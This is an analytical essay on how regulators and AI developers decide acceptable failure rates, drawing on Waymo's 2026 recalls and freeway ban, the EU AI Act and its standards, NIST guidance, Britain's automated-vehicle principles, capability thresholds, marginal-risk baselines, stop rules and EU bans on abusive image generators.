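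California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban applies to both of Waymo's permits, one for commercial service and one for driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driving on all US freeways. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

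On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

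At least one collision had happened in similar circumstances. In May 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped at an intersection where police were directing traffic, moved forward once the cross traffic had cleared, and collided with another car. Nobody reported an injury, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. It is unclear whether this was the collision that led to the recall.

The recalls cover different numbers of vehicles:

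| Date | Problem | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 (fifth generation) | Software updated in November 2025 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 (fifth generation, able to use freeways) | Software updated in June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 (fifth and sixth generations) | No freeway driving until Waymo has a fix |
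| November 2026 | Responding to hand signals | 4,488 (fifth and sixth generations) | Software updated by 6 November 2026 |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that said the November recalls covered 3,871 cars. That number is from the June recall, which excluded sixth-generation cars and any car that could not use freeways without a driver. The figure of 4,488 appears to be the whole driverless fleet. On 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes.

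### What the crash rate leaves out

No known crash resulted from the school-bus violations, so they did not affect Waymo's crash rate. Even if one had seriously injured a child, Waymo would have had four serious crashes instead of three, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 95% to 93%. No limit on the average crash rate, however strict, could have revealed this fault.

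Dividing the violations by miles is not very useful, because a car can pass a stopped school bus only when it meets one. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, in which the fleet drove roughly 15 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The useful figure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the car failed to wait. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the December recall, but the recall filing gives no rate for either people or Waymo's cars.

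These failures came to light partly because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, and because a driver filmed the car overtaking the police. A similar fault could have stayed hidden for much longer where there were no cameras. But Waymo found the first known school-bus violation through its own monitoring, which shows that a company that looks for failures can find ones that cause neither a crash nor a citation.

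Regulators had good reasons to act before anyone was hurt. A car that passes a school bus may hit a child who steps out from behind it, so the absence of a collision can be partly luck. Waymo responded in its filing that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing. This would make a collision less likely, but it leaves children with only that protection, when the law also requires cars to stop.

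The failures were also correlated. When seven cars enter the same kind of closure on one day, the police cannot solve the problem by stopping one driver. The failures also recurred after a correction, which suggested that Waymo did not yet understand all the causes. California's decision relied on this recurrence and did not state an acceptable number of incidents. With a specific limit, such as one entry per 10,000 construction zones passed, Waymo would have known what it had to achieve, but somebody would have had to count the zones its cars passed correctly.

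Crash rates do matter for other events near schools. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, causing minor injuries, according to NHTSA, which opened a separate investigation. Little can be learned from a single incident, since a careful human driver might also have hit the child. Over the whole 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, while human drivers would have injured pedestrians in about 93.

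### Whether the overall benefit should count

Waymo wants people to judge the failures alongside its overall record. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The company also cites the RAND study on early deployment to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology.

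Koopman's concern that cheap driverless travel could increase total mileage is a weaker objection at these crash rates. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injury crashes increased.

The Austin school district's request shows how one might weigh the overall benefit against a specific failure. Suppose Waymo drives 100,000 miles a week in Austin at the times when pupils travel, and human drivers would cover those miles if it stopped. At Austin's human rate of 0.17 serious crashes per million miles, a suspension would lead to one extra serious crash in about 59 weeks of school. If violations continued at the autumn 2025 pace of roughly 1.4 a week, the suspension would prevent about 80 of them in that time. Counting only serious injuries, it would be worthwhile if more than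 one violation in 80 seriously hurt someone.

The evidence cannot settle that question. Nineteen violations without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as 15% per violation. The human drivers who replaced Waymo's cars would also pass some stopped school buses, which weakens the case for a suspension. But many people would give extra weight to harm to a child who had relied on the bus's stop arm for protection, as Koopman's example of the school crossing suggests.

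Waymo says it judges whether its cars are safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it completes before releasing a new version. It does not claim that its crash statistics prove the cars are safe enough, but uses them afterwards to check whether the process worked. By this standard, the school-bus violations are evidence against the process, because the August release passed Waymo's checks with the fault in it.

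A suspension can also be narrow enough to preserve most of the benefit. California banned Waymo from freeways but let it keep operating on other streets. Waymo had taken the same approach earlier in 2026 in a recall over flooded roads, when it restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. Such restrictions are possible once it is known where a fault occurs, even if the fault is not fully understood. They are harder to design for faults involving school buses, which can stop on almost any residential street.

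The argument from overall benefit also lacks the data it needs for freeways. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles. The 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore gives no direct estimate of how many injuries California's ban will cause or prevent.

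## What regulators and developers require

California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways without stating how many incidents it would have tolerated. Most general rules for AI also lack such a number. They describe an acceptable system in words and leave a company or an official to decide what the words mean for a particular product:

| Rule | Maximum failure rate | Who decides what is acceptable | How a company shows compliance |
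|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | None | Mainly the company | Risk records, and tests against thresholds it fixed beforehand |
| US NIST framework (voluntary) | None | Each organisation | No legal requirement |
| Britain's draft principles for automated vehicles | None | The transport secretary | Evidence of careful and competent driving |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | None | Vehicle approval authorities | Safety case, test results and checks on the maker's safety management |
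| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models | None | Mainly the developer | A report that justifies releasing the model |
| Developers' own safety frameworks | None explicit in a 2025 review | The developer | Tests of what the model can do |

### "Acceptable" risk in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, has a high-risk category that includes AI used in hiring, policing and the courts, or as a safety component in a product. *Article 9* (European Commission, official text as amended in July 2026) requires a company that provides such a system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Before selling the system, the company must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The article does not set a threshold or specify who judges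 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A company that fixes its threshold before testing cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but it could still choose a lax one. The article's only guidance is that the thresholds must be appropriate to the system's purpose.

Article 9 deals with unforeseen failures mainly after they happen. Suppose a company sells hiring software that turns out to reject people who took time off for cancer treatment, and nobody could reasonably have predicted this. The company's first risk assessment could have been adequate without mentioning the problem. But the company must also evaluate risks that emerge from its monitoring after the sale, so it would have to add the problem to its assessment once it appeared in the monitoring data.

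The article is stricter than the British ALARP principle in one respect. It requires companies to design out risks as far as is "technically feasible", with no explicit exception for measures that cost far more than they are worth. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, a legal analysis of an earlier draft, called the Commission's approach unworkable and argued for weighing reasonableness and cost. The current text partly does this by covering only risks that design or technical information can "reasonably" reduce and by calling for "appropriate" measures. A regulator could interpret either word to include cost, but companies can't be sure that it will.

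The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and makes the company state the level, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. This could help buyers compare products only if the company chooses an informative measure. A useless screening program can be 99% accurate, as in the first section's example, so a hospital would need separate figures for missed cases and false alarms, and a description of the patients tested.

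These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply to listed uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The last of them had been due in August 2027, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, partly because the technical standards were late.

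These standards could decide what "acceptable" means in practice, because the law presumes that a company complies if it follows an officially published one. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Work on a standard for accuracy started only on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body.

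CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires companies to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. If it takes effect in this form, one company could tolerate 2 missed emergencies per 1,000 patients and another 8, and both might comply. The draft does require companies to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the second company would have trouble defending its limit if most competitors did much better. The text may still change, since the German public comment period ends on 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

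Standards bodies have good reason not to set a single error limit for both hiring software and medical devices. IEC 61508 allows different tolerances for different factories, but its four safety integrity levels give engineers a common scale. A similar scale for AI would let buyers and regulators see when two companies had chosen different limits.

Who writes the standards is also contentious. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in the EU, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work. If those bodies let each company decide how much error to accept, openness about the companies' criteria will matter at least as much.

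### American guidance

The best-known American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. NIST advises organisations to set their own risk tolerance and does not prescribe one. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the framework also calls for organisations to record why they are developing a system, whom it affects and where people will use it. This record is useful preparation for setting a limit, but an organisation can complete it and still accept a very high error rate.

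The framework is voluntary, although Levy and Perl call it a reference standard around the world. They report that the US had no binding federal AI law as of early 2026. A 2023 presidential order had required safety tests from leading developers, but a new administration revoked it in 2025.

Letting organisations choose how much error to accept works best when they bear the losses from their own errors. A warehouse that uses AI to forecast demand is left with unsold stock when the forecast is too high. A bank that uses AI to screen loans loses little when the software wrongly rejects a good applicant, but the applicant may lose a house. The bank will therefore probably tolerate more of these errors than the applicant would.

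American companies still face limits in particular industries. The Food and Drug Administration judged IDx-DR against numerical pass marks, and the road safety regulator can seek a recall over a dangerous fault without first setting an acceptable failure rate.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles for deciding which cars may drive themselves. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three possible standards:

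- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Everyone who answered the commissions' consultation agreed that automated cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions therefore recommended leaving the choice to the transport secretary.

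In June 2026, the Department for Transport (DfT) proposed the "competent and careful" standard, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that this is already stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

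DfT gives several reasons for not setting a standard above careful and competent. Nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it, and people associated mostly the same behaviour with both standards. Adding stricter British requirements to those in the draft UN regulation would also slow approvals and delay any reduction in deaths.

The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because "careful and competent" lacks one too. DfT itself says that no clear definition emerged from the responses. The argument about delay is stronger, for the reasons RAND gave in its study of early deployment, but it depends on the cars being safer than the drivers they replace.

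### Behaviour in place of statistics

Some people suggested a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a safety record as good as that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this because Britain has no large driverless fleet to provide the data, and collision figures are available only after a car is on the road. Collision rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable.

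A rough calculation supports DfT on serious harm. About 30,000 people die or are seriously injured on British roads each year, over roughly 330 billion miles of driving, which is one per 11 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 33 million miles without such a casualty to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than average. A pilot with 50 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take about 13 years to cover that distance. Minor collisions are common enough for a pilot to measure their rate much sooner. The main obstacle to comparing that rate with human drivers' is that their minor collisions are poorly recorded.

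DfT instead proposes ten principles, most of which describe how a car should behave. A car should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and behave predictably. It should also follow temporary restrictions such as roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. Waymo's cars had trouble with roadworks and police hand signals in 2026 while their crash rate stayed very low, so testing behaviour could catch faults that a limit on crashes would miss.

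Another principle is that cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. This would rule out Koopman's imaginary fleet, which cuts total deaths but kills only children on school crossings.

It is difficult to infer safety on the road from good behaviour during an assessment. DfT assumes that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, cars as a group will be as safe as such drivers. That kind of assumption is safer to make about a human learner than about a car. A car could pass every test at roadworks and still misread an unusual arrangement of cones, so the assessment needs to cover many more situations than an ordinary driving test.

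It would also help to define the imaginary driver more precisely. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering whether to judge cars that keep themselves in lane against a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This standard would exclude the mediocre drivers whom some people would call competent, but examiners would still have to judge whether a car met it.

DfT's *Automated vehicles*, a companion paper with the same main title, summarises 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents thought the government relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers and compared this unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. Others suggested checking the quality of design and testing before approval, then comparing the cars with human drivers once there was enough data. The second suggestion is sensible. The Act partly provides for it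 by requiring the transport secretary to report each year on how safely the cars are driving, but the draft principles do not specify what result would lead to the cars being taken off the road.

The draft UN regulation, which countries could use to approve automated driving systems, similarly requires an automated car to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". A manufacturer would need a safety case, a system for managing safety and a way to monitor its cars in use, and the authorities would examine its testing methods. The aim is a system free from "unreasonable risk", a phrase some British respondents considered too vague to apply. When DfT published its proposal in June 2026, countries had not yet adopted the regulation, but DfT expected it to take effect in early 2027 if they did.

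### Why AI developers limit capabilities

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or stop a release. One might be the ability to give a beginner substantial help making a biological weapon. Capability thresholds limit what a model could contribute to a harm, unlike the limits that aviation and nuclear regulators set on the probability of a harm.

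Developers can test a model's capabilities in weeks, but they have few or no past cases from which to estimate the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control. The probability also depends on things outside the model. Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a weapon, each with a 0.1% chance of success, for an expected 0.02 successes a year. If a new model raises each group's chance to 0.3%, the expected number rises to 0.06. If the model's availability also encourages another 20 groups to try, it rises to 0.12. The additional attempts double the risk without changing the model's score on any capability test.

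*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, not as the estimate itself. The scores omit who might misuse a model, what they would target and which other steps they would need to complete. They are still useful as an early warning, because a model that cannot help with any step of an attack adds little to the risk of one, however many groups use it.

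Developers also apply their thresholds differently. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Meta's framework uses them to trigger outcomes such as not releasing a model or stopping its development. Anthropic and OpenAI use a series of levels, each with its own safeguards. If two companies found the same dangerous ability, one could therefore cancel the release while the other strengthened its security and went ahead.

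Most frameworks assess each danger separately and do not explain how to judge the combined risk. If a model had five independent ways to cause a catastrophe, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 1 in 200. A company that accepted each risk separately would be taking on this combined risk without having considered it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) comes closer to setting limits on probability and harm. Under the code, developers are expected to set criteria for acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin for weak tests, failed safeguards and later improvements in the model. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit such margins. Developers may express their risk estimates as scores, matrices or probabilities. One example in the code uses the placeholders "X-Y%" for the probability and "X-Y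 EUR" for the damage, but the code does not propose a specific tolerance.

The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. This threshold is easy to check, but it measures computation rather than how often the model fails or how much harm it does.

Touzet and colleagues suggest a different arrangement. Developers would estimate the probability and severity of each path to harm, independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the results with tolerances that society had set in advance. Like Levy and Perl's two-stage test, this would stop developers from choosing their own limit. The estimates would be the weak point. If experts put the yearly chance of an attack anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would not settle whether to release the model. The process would at least reveal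 the disagreement, which a capability score can hide.

### Risk compared with what already exists

Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds over a chosen baseline. If a chatbot only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, withholding the chatbot may prevent little harm. European transport regulators use a related principle, that a new system must introduce no more risk than the best existing ones.

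The result depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers variously compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Take a model that gives a would-be attacker a 3% chance of success:

| Baseline | Attacker's chance with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5% | 2.5 percentage points |
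| The developer's previous model | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| A competitor's current model | 3% | None |

By the last comparison, the new model is harmless, but the competitor could have justified its own release in the same way, by pointing to a third company. The chance of a successful attack would be six times what it was without AI, although each company might truthfully say that it had added little or nothing. Repeated non-inferiority trials can similarly let error rates drift upwards. The remedy for both is to keep one fixed baseline.

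If a competitor withdrew its model or improved the model's safeguards, attackers would have to rely on the remaining model. The remaining model's marginal risk would then rise from nothing to as much as 2.5 percentage points, even though it had not changed. A developer that uses this baseline should therefore repeat the assessment when other models change.

### What takes the place of a number

When nobody can show that a system's failure rate is low enough, one way regulators and developers can limit the damage is to narrow its operating domain. Britain's draft principles would allow a car to drive itself only within the limits of its design, and the FDA authorised IDx-DR with a single model of camera. A narrower domain reduces the number of unfamiliar cases, but the system, or somebody watching it, must recognise when it has left that domain.

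Staged release starts with a small group of users, often the developer's own staff. If something goes wrong, a developer can withdraw a model it has kept on its own servers, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know very little about how companies decide to use a new model internally, so the most advanced systems may get the least outside scrutiny when they are newest.

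Monitoring protects better with a stop rule, which sets in advance what result will suspend or end use. Suppose a hospital tolerates one missed fracture per 1,000 scans and will suspend its software after 18 misses in the first 10,000. Software that misses an average of one fracture per 1,000 scans has about a 1% chance of being suspended unnecessarily, while software that misses three has about a 99% chance of being suspended. The hospital has to find the misses, for example by having doctors recheck scans. The rule also can't prevent a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

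The EU code expects developers to add safeguards, halt deployment or recall a model if its risk is unacceptable. Without a number like the hospital's 18 misses, a company under commercial pressure can keep deciding that the risk is acceptable.

Developers may also write a safety case to justify a release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have started to use them for particular dangers. Writing out the argument helps reviewers find its gaps, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence. A safety case is most convincing when it relies on limits outside the model, such as a lack of access to dangerous equipment.

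The strictest alternative to an error limit is a ban on a use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Nobody may sell a system built for these purposes, whatever its error rate.

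Ordinary image generators are harder to regulate, since users may trick them into making the same images. The ban covers them if that result is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Suppose users make a million attempts a month and the safeguards block 99.9% of them. The generator would still produce 1,000 illegal images, and a regulator would have to decide whether that reduction was sufficient.
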